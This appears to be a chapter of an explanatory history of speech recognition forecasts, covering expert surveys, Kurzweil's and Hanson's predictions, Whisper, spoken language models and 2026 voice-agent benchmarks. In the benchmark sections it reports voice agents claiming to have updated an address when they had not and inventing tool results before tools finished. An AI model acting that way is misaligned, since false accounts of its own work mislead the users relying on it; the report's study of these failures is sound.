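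### Answers in centuries

A few respondents gave dates centuries away. Moore's 2005 paper lists the mean and the latest date for each statement, and the means are often far from the medians.

| Statement | Survey | Median | Mean | Latest date | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute phone conversation | 1997 | 2050 | 2128 | 4001 | 30% |
| Ten-minute phone conversation | 2003 | 2050 | 2086 | 3579 | 34% |
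| Accuracy of a human transcriber | 1997 | 2020 | 2046 | 3001 | 9% |
| Accuracy of a human transcriber | 2003 | 2030 | 2039 | 3827 | 19% |
| People dictate most text | 2003 | 2100 | 2033 | 2300 | 47% |

The median is the middle answer, so it would be the same if the person who wrote 4001 had written 2101, but the mean depends on the size of every answer. In 1997, about 57 people gave a year for the phone conversation. Without the answer of 4001, their mean would fall from 2128 to about 2095. That is still 45 years after the median, so other people must also have given very late dates.

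The last row shows the opposite effect. Nobody can average "never" with a number, so the mean leaves those answers out, while the median counts them as later than any date. Almost half of the respondents in 2003 thought that people would never dictate most of their text, so the mean of 2033 covers only the rest, who were much more optimistic.

In 1997, the mean across the original twelve statements was 2056 and the median was 2010, so speech researchers expected to wait about 60 years by the mean and 13 by the median. The median is the better summary here because a handful of people can move the mean by decades. The 2016 version of *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, which covers the first four surveys, also warns that some answers may have been whimsical.

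The figures show signs of this. In 1997, the latest date given for three different statements was 3001, which suggests that a single respondent gave all three. Moore had called that survey "Prospects for the Next Millennium", and 3001 is the first year after that millennium. In 2003, the odd date 3827 appears twice. Another participant wrote that the need for speech research had ended in 1984, meaning that there had already been too much of it.

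The "never" answers are better evidence of deep pessimism. About a third of the specialists in each of the first three surveys said that a machine would never pass as human in a ten-minute phone call. Far more of them chose "never" than could have written a date centuries away. The overall figures for "never" are weaker evidence, because the statements about hoarse workers and the end of speech research account for 60% of such answers in 1997. Without those two statements, the share falls from 17% to about 8%.

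(The median for television captions in 1997 was 2010, which Moore and Marxer list as 3 years after the survey. That looks like a misprint for 13, and it appears in both versions of their paper.)

### How much changed by 2021

The fourth survey was the first in which the median wait fell. Moore and Marxer suggest this was due to Apple's launch of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They point to large language models and convincing synthetic speech to explain the drop in 2021.

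They describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, but the evidence for that is mixed. The median wait over the original twelve statements fell only from ten years to nine, so the median date moved five years later while six years passed. The big changes were in responses about the phone conversation and in the share of "never" answers. Nobody in 2021 said "never" to either of the two statements about human-level performance.

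Only 21 people answered that year, though, despite a large online audience. Even if one in ten attendees believed that a machine would never pass as human on the phone, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about 11% of the time, and this sample was not random. Thirteen of the 21 gave their names, which Moore and Marxer take as a sign of diligence, but it may equally mean that confident people were more likely to reply. Some medians also moved later, which does not fit a surge of optimism. For example, the median date by which most mobile searches would use speech moved from 2025 to 2042.

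The median forecast for equalling the average transcriber was 2030, even though the system of Xiong and colleagues had narrowly beaten professional transcribers on telephone calls five years before the survey. The respondents presumably had in mind a much wider range of speakers, rooms and accents, but the statement mentions none of these.

The surveys also asked when most recognisers would abandon the methods of the IBM group. In 2003, 47% of respondents said "never" for n-grams and 41% for hidden Markov models. By 2015 both figures were 9%, and the median date for abandoning hidden Markov models had moved from 2040 to 2025. Since many specialists in 2003 expected the field to keep using these methods indefinitely, their dates for human-level performance were probably partly forecasts of what the methods could achieve.

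### Kurzweil's dates and the specialists'

In 2003 the survey added predictions from two books by Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The respondents thought nearly all of them were far too early.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Median in 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People dictate most text | 2009 | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |
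| An intelligent answering machine questions callers | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between two speakers | 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| People use computers mostly by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines for people with hearing loss | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

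The exception was the listening machine, on which Kurzweil and the respondents of 2003 differed by one year. Even that agreement is doubtful, because Moore's timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, lists Kurzweil's "listening machines for the deaf" under 2009.

Kurzweil extrapolated from what he called the law of accelerating returns, according to which the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book and judged 86% of them correct: 115 entirely and 12 "essentially", meaning that they would come true within a year or two. Earlier that year he had counted only 108 predictions in the book and claimed success on 102, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Outside assessors were harsher, finding about as many of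 the predictions for 2009 wrong as right, as Armstrong recalls in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*. He considered that pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

The translating telephone shows why the scores differ so much. Kurzweil had written that people would commonly use such telephones by 2009. He conceded that nobody could buy one as of June that year, but Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English, went on sale in October. He argued that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous. Respondents at the ASRU workshop that December gave a median date of 2040 for translating telephones. Kurzweil was asking whether a product existed and had some buyers, while the specialists were probably thinking of two strangers having an ordinary conversation. The journalist John Rennie argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that most of Kurzweil's predictions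 had so many loopholes that they bordered on the unfalsifiable.

The prediction about dictation is easier to judge. In the original passage, reproduced on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, Kurzweil predicted that dictation software would create most text in 2009, though people would still use keyboards. He pointed out in 2010 that a free dictation app had become very popular on the iPhone. That is evidence that dictation worked on a phone, but not that people dictated most of what they wrote.

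Kurzweil's general defence was that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so being only a few years early should count in his favour. His example was a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a version of Turing's test by 2029. If it happened in 2033, he said, he would lose the money but his vision would be essentially correct. This defence is reasonable against a forecast of "never", but weaker against a specialist who also gave a date, because the fair test is then whose date was closer.

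People in the software industry made forecasts as bold as Kurzweil's. Moore's timeline quotes Bill Gates telling an audience at Carnegie Mellon in 2008 that Microsoft expected speech to overtake typing for internet searches in five years. In the 2015 survey, two years after that deadline, 44% of respondents said that speech would never replace text-based search, though replacing it is a stronger claim than overtaking it. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said in December 2015 that computers would understand people perfectly within five years. A month later he predicted that computers would recognize speech as well as people do within three years, but added that "understanding is a different story".

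### How much speech would a machine have to hear?

Moore also tried to measure how far the statistical method was from human performance. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) started from published tests in which Lamel and colleagues had trained a broadcast-news recogniser on different amounts of speech. In one series, the word error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech and 21.0% with 140 hours. When Moore plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the hours, the points lay close to a straight line. Each doubling of the data therefore lowered the error rate by about the same amount, roughly 1.3 percentage points in this series.

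Getting from 21% to zero at 1.3 points per doubling takes about 16 more doublings, which would turn 140 hours into about 9 million. Moore's own extrapolations gave 3 to 10 million hours from one set of tests and 600,000 to 800,000 from another.

He compared this with what people hear. Recordings of families suggested that a child of two or three hears about 800 hours of speech a year. He found no published data for adults, so he roughly estimated 2,000 hours a year from conversation, radio and television. These figures give about 10,000 hours by the age of ten, when children already recognise speech well, and 150,000 by the age of eighty. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, and one with almost no errors would need as much speech as a person hears in 4 to 70 lifetimes.

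Moore concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed methods that learned more from the data it had. *There's No Data Like More Data*, an earlier version of the argument, had put the requirement at up to 10 million hours, or 100 lifetimes, and suggested that researchers might be squandering their data.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It extends a line measured up to 140 hours to amounts tens of thousands of times larger, and no error rate can follow such a line below zero, so it must bend somewhere. It also sets a target that people don't reach. On the line from 26.4% to 21.0%, an error rate of 6%, about what professional transcribers managed on telephone calls between strangers, would take about 400,000 hours, less than a twentieth of the figure for zero. (Broadcast news is different material, so this is only a rough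 comparison.)

Moore estimated how much data the methods of 2003 would need, but he did not turn his figures into a date. The figures were strong evidence that those methods learned far less from each hour of speech than a child does. They gave much weaker support to the idea that data could not close the gap, since they did not show that 400,000 hours, or even several million, would remain unobtainable.

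His timeline also measures progress by how much noise would make a human listener perform as badly as the machine. By that measure, recognisers improved by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task, but by only 0.2 overall. At the slower rate, a 10-decibel improvement would take 50 years.

### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, used a different kind of extrapolation to forecast general AI. After listening to the talks at an AI conference in 2012, he guessed that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human abilities, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson inferred that at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

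The calculation is short. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, and continues at the same rate, then:

years left = T ÷ f − T

At 5% in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain. Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about a dozen more experts, mostly at conferences and talks. He asked them about their own subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have picked the areas that had since done well.

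| Expert and subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 |

Natural language processing, which covers most work on getting computers to handle human language, was among the faster-moving fields. Cardie's answer in 2013 implies human-level ability in about 2093. Henry Kautz gave 10% for language in 2016, which implies 2196, but he had noticed progress speeding up in the previous five years. Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie and added that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in 20 years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. The centuries-long estimates drawn from the answers of Hanson's experts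 come from extrapolating to human-level performance, mostly in other subfields, and are not forecasts of when speech recognition would become usable.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* combines the answers into a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives the same figure, since 380 years minus the 8 that had already passed is 372. The figure assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

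AI Impacts then applied the same method to a larger survey of machine learning researchers from 2016. Those respondents estimated the progress in their area since they had started working in it, and 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The two results are more than three centuries apart, mainly because they came from different groups of respondents.

Experience explains part of it. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Among respondents to the 2016 survey, the median was 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience, 86 for those with at least ten and 142 for those with at least twenty. The last figure is uncertain because only eight people were in that group, but the pattern makes sense if most of the progress was recent, because a veteran's average rate of progress includes the earlier, slower years. Newcomers may also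 overrate the progress they have seen. When Moore asked speech researchers directly for dates in 2009, however, he found no correlation between time in the field and optimism.

### The objections, and Hanson's answer

The method's most doubtful assumption is a constant rate of progress. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in its first twenty years, and the distance covered then doubles every five years. The field gets there in about 22 more years, instead of the 380 it would need at a constant rate. The experts' reports give some support to acceleration. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their area was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* states that only one of Hanson's experts observed acceleration, but its table lists four of the nine who gave a view.

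The inputs to research were not constant either. Critics of the method estimate that the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson asked. If 5% of progress takes that much growth, the remaining 95% would take nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Evolution produced human brains with far fewer resources, so the critics conclude that the last part of the progress must need far less growth than the extrapolation implies. Their argument assumes that computing power is the main limit on AI. Someone who thinks the field lacks ideas would not find it decisive, but would still have to explain why ideas should arrive at a constant rate.

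The percentages are vague because nobody has defined a unit of distance to human-level analogical reasoning. Small differences matter a great deal when the percentages are low, and changing an answer from 5% to 10% removes 200 years from the forecast. The sample is also uneven. Timothy Meese, who answered 5%, studies early visual processing in humans, so his answer may not measure progress in AI at all. And human-level AI might not depend on the median subfield, since a few methods could work across many subfields, or an important subfield might not exist yet.

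In September 2019 Hanson again said that human-level AI was at least one century away, and perhaps several, in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He knew that researchers usually say 40 or 50 years when asked directly, but he did not think anyone should believe them. He argued that people thinking about a distant, abstract event rely on simple theories and neglect the messy details. He thought a researcher who has spent twenty years on the same hard problems knows those details, and is a better guide to the pace of work on them.

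He also doubted that a sudden breakthrough would invalidate the calculation. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he saw no sign that AI was different. Each earlier boom had produced demonstrations that amazed people at the time. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was an unusually large step, but thought comparable steps had occurred occasionally over the previous 70 years. He said experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that had made the game easier than most real tasks.

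This is a serious defence of asking veterans about their own work, but it does not address the objection about growing inputs. It also does little to justify straight-line extrapolation, since a field can speed up through many small improvements as well as through a few large ones. Hanson acknowledged that past experience is a guide only while researchers face similar problems with similar tools, people and incentives, and that "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant".

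## How machines came to act on spoken requests, 2010 to 2026

When Fortner wrote in May 2010 that speech recognition had stalled, researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft were already replacing the statistical recogniser's acoustic model with a neural network. The acoustic model scores how well a slice of sound fits each hidden state. The old version compared the sound with a set of bell curves for each state. The new one fed about a tenth of a second of sound into a network with several layers, which gave a probability for each of thousands of states.

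A hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, but the network gives the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the network gives silence and the vowel in "mug" a probability of 0.3 each. If silence makes up 20% of the training recordings and that vowel 1%, dividing the probabilities by these shares gives scores of 1.5 and 30, so the sound is much stronger evidence for the vowel.

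The rest of the recogniser stayed the same, but Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2011, about a year after Fortner's essay, that the change had cut the word error rate on telephone conversations by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Researchers soon used neural networks for the language model too. A recurrent network updates a running summary of the preceding words after each new one, instead of looking only at the last two, so after "the keys to the old cupboard" it has a fair chance of predicting "are".

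### One network for the whole job

An end-to-end system replaces the separate acoustic and language models with a single network trained to turn sound into text. The main difficulty is timing, because a recording has many more slices than its transcript has letters, and nobody has marked which slice belongs to which letter. Alex Graves and colleagues published one solution in 2006. Their network outputs either a letter or a blank for every slice, and the program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With "_" as the blank, "mm_ugg" and "_muu_g" both become "mug". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the right word, so the network can learn the timing without labels for each slice.

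Deep Speech 2, from the Chinese company Baidu, used this method. In 2015 its developers claimed that it was competitive with human transcribers on English read aloud (*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, 2025).

Other end-to-end systems have an encoder, which turns the whole recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the text piece by piece:

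P(W | sound) = P(w1 | sound) × P(w2 | w1, sound) × P(w3 | w1, w2, sound) × …

The decoder predicts each new piece of text from the audio and all the text it has written so far. It is therefore also a language model, and it can write fluent words that nobody spoke.

### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human accuracy on telephone conversations. Xiong and colleagues published the result in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). To measure the human error rate, they put the test recordings through Microsoft's existing weekly transcription process, in which one professional typed what was said and another listened and corrected the errors.

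IBM doubted that people were so inaccurate and ran its own test. It hired three transcribers, had a fourth person check their work, and reported the best result. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that machines could reach human parity on calls between strangers but had not yet done so, and that parity on calls between friends and relatives was "a distant dream".

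| Word error rate | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on the calls between strangers, which equalled IBM's figure for people.

Both measurements of human accuracy are reasonable, because accuracy depends on how carefully people transcribe. Earlier work cited in the Microsoft paper, on a different set of calls, found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. The reference transcripts used for scoring were also made by people, so when a transcriber and the reference disagree about a mumbled word, the transcriber may be right.

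The test also gave Microsoft's transcribers less of the context that Pierce thought people used to guess words. They heard only short fragments from one side of the call, just as the recogniser did.

IBM had the stronger case about calls between friends. Almost all the available training data consisted of conversations between strangers, so it prepared recognisers for only one of the two tests. Their error rate nearly doubled on calls between friends, while the error rate of IBM's best transcriber rose by only a third. By 2017, on one much-studied kind of call, machines were about as accurate as a professional transcriber working at normal speed.

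### Whisper and the hours of speech

Training on a much wider variety of audio helped OpenAI's Whisper (2022) deal with unfamiliar material. Its developers collected 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with whatever transcripts came with it, and filtered out transcripts that appeared to be the work of other speech recognisers. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts. Whisper consists of an encoder and a decoder, and markers at the start of the decoder's text specify the language spoken and whether to transcribe or translate it.

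The developers tested Whisper on collections of recordings it had not trained on. They compared it with a recogniser that had trained on a standard set of audiobooks and matched Whisper on that set's test. On other recordings, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. The developers also gave 25 recordings to professional transcription services. The services that used only human transcribers beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and one whose staff had computer assistance beat it by 1.15 points.

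These amounts of data are close to what Moore's 2003 extrapolation implied, about 400,000 hours for an error rate of 6%. OpenAI trained a later version, Whisper large-v3, on a million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and four million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed. Together, these are more than 30 lifetimes of listening by Moore's estimate of how much speech people hear. He was right that the machines learned far less from each hour than a child does. But training on more data, which he had considered an unsatisfactory route to human performance, brought recognisers most of the way to that level.

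### Language models that take in speech

Whisper turns a spoken request into text but does not act on it. The simplest way to build a voice assistant is to have a recogniser pass its transcript to a text model and a synthesiser read the answer aloud, an arrangement usually called a cascade. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong baseline for many tasks. It has three drawbacks. The transcript leaves out tone of voice, so a sarcastic "oh, great" looks like praise. The text model cannot check the audio when the recogniser makes a mistake. The delays also add up, because each program waits for the one before it.

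A spoken language model takes in the sound itself. A request that lasts three seconds, such as the one about the blue mug, goes through these steps (the numbers are typical, but designs vary):

1. The microphone records 16,000 numbers a second, or 48,000 in all.
2. A speech encoder turns them into 150 vectors, one for each fiftieth of a second. The encoder may be part of an existing recogniser such as Whisper.
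3. An adapter merges neighbouring vectors, leaving about 38, and converts them into the form in which the language model represents words.
4. The language model treats the result as part of its prompt and predicts the answer one piece at a time.
5. If the answer is to be spoken, the model also predicts codes for short stretches of sound, and a speech decoder turns the codes into a sound wave.

Developers usually train the encoder, the language model and the decoder separately, and then train the adapter to connect them. By then the language model has already learned from text, which matters a great deal. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compares models that continue a passage of speech. Models trained only on speech reproduced the local patterns of speech sounds almost as well as models that also generated text internally, but produced much weaker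 language.

A chain can outperform some direct models. *FDB v3 demo* reports a test in which speakers hesitate and correct themselves while making requests that require software tools. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks, while a chain completed 45% and did better than two of the five direct models. The chain was the slowest, at 10.1 seconds, compared with 4.3 to 8.4 seconds for the others.

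The newest systems combine the two designs. They again separate the part that talks from the part that reasons, but the user no longer has to wait in silence. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, it passes questions that need searching or reasoning to another model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. Developers who use the API can choose the reasoning model, such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

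### How well voice agents did in 2026

*Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes four tests that cover most of what a voice agent has to do. The scores are from the firm's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of mid-November 2026.

| Test | What counts as success | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | A right answer to a spoken reasoning question | 99.7% | StepAudio 3 Realtime |
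| Full Duplex Bench (part) | Handling pauses, turns, interruptions and murmurs of "mm-hmm" | 98.9% | StepAudio 3 Realtime |
| Speech Agent Arena | The right final action for a human caller | 94.8% | Grok Voice 3.0 |
| τ-Voice | The right outcome of a simulated customer-service call | 79.9% | Phonic 1 (High) |

Big Bench Audio has 1,000 questions spoken in 23 synthetic voices. In some, the model has to count the fruit in a list of possessions or decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start. In "web of lies" questions, one person tells the truth, a second says the first lies, a third says the second lies, and the model has to work out whether the last person is telling the truth.

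These puzzles can be much harder for models when spoken. According to *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), two open models, Qwen and Phi-4, solved 87% and 92% of written web-of-lies puzzles but did no better than chance on spoken ones. On most other types of question, their scores were less than 8 points lower with speech than with text. The models seemed to lose track of who had said what, since their scores rose by 16 and 24 points when they were instructed to list the people first.

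The best commercial models no longer have this problem. Grok Voice 3.0 scored 98.5% on Big Bench Audio, so it must have solved about 94% of the webs of lies even if all its mistakes were on them. Google's models improved in the same way between versions. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) includes a test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.477 when it heard the question and 0.561 when it read it, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 and 0.589. Smaller speech models still reason worse from sound than text models do from text, and *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) finds that the difference is larger on tasks that require more reasoning.

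The Arena is the closest of the four to ordinary use, because real people make the calls. Each participant carries out the same errand with two unnamed agents and then chooses the better one. One errand is to book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time has gone, and another is to order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. An agent succeeds if it makes the right booking or order, whatever it says during the call. The score excludes calls in which the participant abandoned the task or changed it too much. There are only 15 errands, all fairly simple, but 94.8% is high by any standard the field has used. Makhoul and colleagues set about the same level as a long-term goal in 1989, at least 95% of a user's sentences, though the Arena counts whole errands.

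### Longer calls, and voice against text

τ-Voice is harder. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, took 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test for text agents and had a simulated customer make the requests by phone. In one of them, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to establish who is calling, follow the company's rules and change the right records, and it passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Because the tasks are the same, the results show how much an agent loses when it has to work by voice.

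At the start of 2026, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The best voice agent completed 51% over a clear line with an American speaker, and 38% when the calls had varied accents, street noise and interruptions. In some failures, the agent misheard a name even after the caller had spelled it out, and could not get past the identity check. In others, it reasoned badly or said it had updated an address when it had not.

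The best voice score then rose quickly, from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to *𝜏-voice*, an account by Sierra, the company behind the test. The largest jump, 29 points in about two months, came from an xAI model that reasons before it answers. By the end of October, Sierra's leaderboard listed GPT-Live-1 as completing 84.7% of the English tasks. That would match the text result, but Sierra has released a second version of the test whose scores are not comparable with the first. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test itself, gives the same model 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra behind it.

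Success on complicated requests now depends more on time to think than on hearing. In Artificial Analysis's results, Gemini 3.8 Live completes 30.1% of the customer-service calls in its standard form and 68.6% with extended thinking. On the Arena's simple errands, the standard form does slightly better, with 93.2% against 89.1%, and participants clearly prefer it.

### Changed minds, interruptions and several speakers

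People interrupt, add things and change their minds. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), an agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim needs when the caller says that the address they gave earlier was for work, not home. The agent has to stop talking, change the address, and carry on from the right point without repeating what the caller has already heard.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how five commercial agents handled changes to requests already under way in November 2026. A simulated user made five requests at once, which took the agent's tools between 5 and 60 seconds to complete. While the tools were running, the user asked for one result first, withdrew a request or added another. Without any change, the agents reported all the required results in 80% of cases on average. That fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user changed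 the order and 59% when the user added a request. The agents nearly always dealt with the added request, but sometimes left out earlier ones.

The agents had different weaknesses. GPT-Live-1 still reported the result of a withdrawn request in 60% of cases. GPT-Realtime-2 put the urgent result first in only 10% of cases. After a change of plan, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes invented results, occasionally before the tool had finished running. Each agent was tested on only 20 cases of each kind, so a difference of 5 or 10 percentage points between agents means little.

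In other trials the user interrupted a five-item report, either to ask for a pause or to put a question.

| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Information lost after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 80% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 5% | 0% | 80% |

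Every agent answered the question, but most then lost track of the report or resumed from the wrong place. He and colleagues point out that an agent may have sent audio the user's device has not yet played, and that if it treats that audio as heard, it will skip information the user never heard.

This is a good reason not to read too much into the near-perfect scores on Full Duplex Bench, which tests whether an agent handles an interruption well when it occurs, not whether it finishes its job afterwards. The results also depend on the version of the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 points, but on the part that Artificial Analysis uses, GPT-Live-1 scores 94.9% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 95.7%.

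Handling requests from several people in a room is harder still. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of two to seven people sharing one voice agent. For example, a child on the way to the airport wants to stop at a park, but a parent has to arrive by ten, so the agent has to check whether there is time and get the parent's approval. A session succeeds only if the agent deals correctly with every person's request and reveals nothing private. The best systems succeeded in 65% of sessions with tools and 62% of those without, and no open model reached 20%. The capable systems did worse with larger groups. The best open model still failed in 69% of sessions after the researchers removed overlaps between speakers and supplied notes on who was speaking and what they meant, so most of its difficulty was not with hearing.

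### Accents, noise and exact values

According to the published breakdown of the τ-Voice results, accents lowered the average score of early 2026 agents on retail tasks by 10 points. Interruptions and other conversational behaviour lowered it by 7, and noise by 4. With accents, the score of xAI's agent fell by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1. All these models have successors, so the figures don't show how well current agents cope. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), released in July, reports that real accents, emotion, noise and conversation still expose recognition errors that the usual tests on clean speech miss.

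Exact values are a clearer weakness. In December 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reported results on 300 recordings of workplace speech full of file paths, phone numbers, email addresses and similar values. Whisper large-v3 and a recogniser from Nvidia both had word error rates near 10%, but that figure doesn't show how often they got the values right. Whisper's transcripts preserved 87% of them and Nvidia's 79%. If the errors are independent, Whisper will get five dictated values all right only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

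Nearly all these tests use English, and most use synthetic voices and simulated callers. The voices in Joi-Bench-Task had no background noise. A real caller with a cold, a strong regional accent and a bad line may get worse results than any in these tests, but can also notice a mistake and correct it.

### Robots that follow instructions

For a robot, a large language model solves one half of the problem and leaves the other. It knows that a sponge is useful for a spilled drink, but not whether there is a sponge in the room or whether the robot can pick it up. Google's SayCan system (2022) combined the two kinds of knowledge by choosing the action with the highest product:

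P(the action helps with the request) × P(the robot can do it now)

The language model supplies the first probability, and a network trained on the robot's attempts supplies the second. Suppose the language model gives "find a vacuum cleaner" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but the robot has a 0.02 chance of finding a vacuum cleaner and a 0.9 chance of finding a sponge. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot looks for the sponge. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

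A year later Google DeepMind's RT-2 did everything with one network, which took in a camera image and an instruction and produced arm movements as strings of numbers, the way a language model produces words. It succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings it had not trained on, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

The instructions in this work were mostly text, but a speech recogniser can produce that text from spoken requests. By 2026, a robot that heard "Leave the blue mug on the table" was more likely to drop the mug than to misunderstand the sentence. The ten trials of a service robot and the 301 failed household tasks described earlier both indicate that robots failed more often at carrying out a plan than at making one.

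### The speech forecasts scored

The table takes the forecasts about speech and language from earlier in the story and compares each with the results up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider (1960): significant speech recognition | 1965 | Missed |
| Bar-Hillel (1960): no imaginable program can tell which kind of pen holds the toy box | Never | Wrong; language models do this easily |
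| Dreyfus (1965): everyday language is intractable for digital computers | Never | Wrong |
| Pierce (1969): no machine can type whatever anyone says without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language | None | Half wrong, as explained below |
| ARPA's study group (1971): 1,000 words with under 10% semantic errors | 1976 | Met |
| Reddy (1976): a connected-speech system for $20,000 | 1986 | Missed; it came later |
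| Makhoul and colleagues (1989): continuous dictation good enough for some everyday uses | About 1999 | Met by 1997 |
| Levinson (1993): human-level recognition everywhere | 2033 to 2043 | Open, but probably too late |
| Levinson (1993): a machine that converses like a person | After the participants' lifetimes | Open, but probably too late |
| Speech researchers' median (1997): the accuracy of a human transcriber | 2020 | About right |
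| Speech researchers' median (2009): the same | 2035 | Too late for most clear recordings |
| Speech researchers' median (1997 to 2009): a ten-minute phone call with a machine that passes as human | 2050 | Open; the tests of 2026 measure tasks, not whether callers notice |
| Kurzweil (1999): people dictate most text | 2009 | Missed |
| Gates (2008): speech overtakes typing for internet searches | 2013 | Missed |
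| Fortner (2010): existing methods will not reach human accuracy | Never | The methods changed, and accuracy came close within seven years |
| O'Brien (2010): recognisers will not compete with professional medical and legal transcribers | Never | Doubtful; machines matched professionals on some phone calls by 2017 |
| Huang (2015): computers understand people perfectly | 2020 | Missed |
| Huang (2016): computers recognise speech as well as people | 2019 | Met on calls between strangers, missed in general |

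Some of these verdicts depend on how much the forecast covers. The 1997 median was three or four years too late judged by the test on telephone calls, but too early if matching a human transcriber's accuracy has to include noisy rooms and every accent.

The specialists gave their most pessimistic median date for human-level transcription in the 2009 survey, just before neural networks began to cut the error rate. Those who thought in 2003 that recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models and n-grams were also wrong. They had extrapolated from a real slowdown that was limited to one family of methods.

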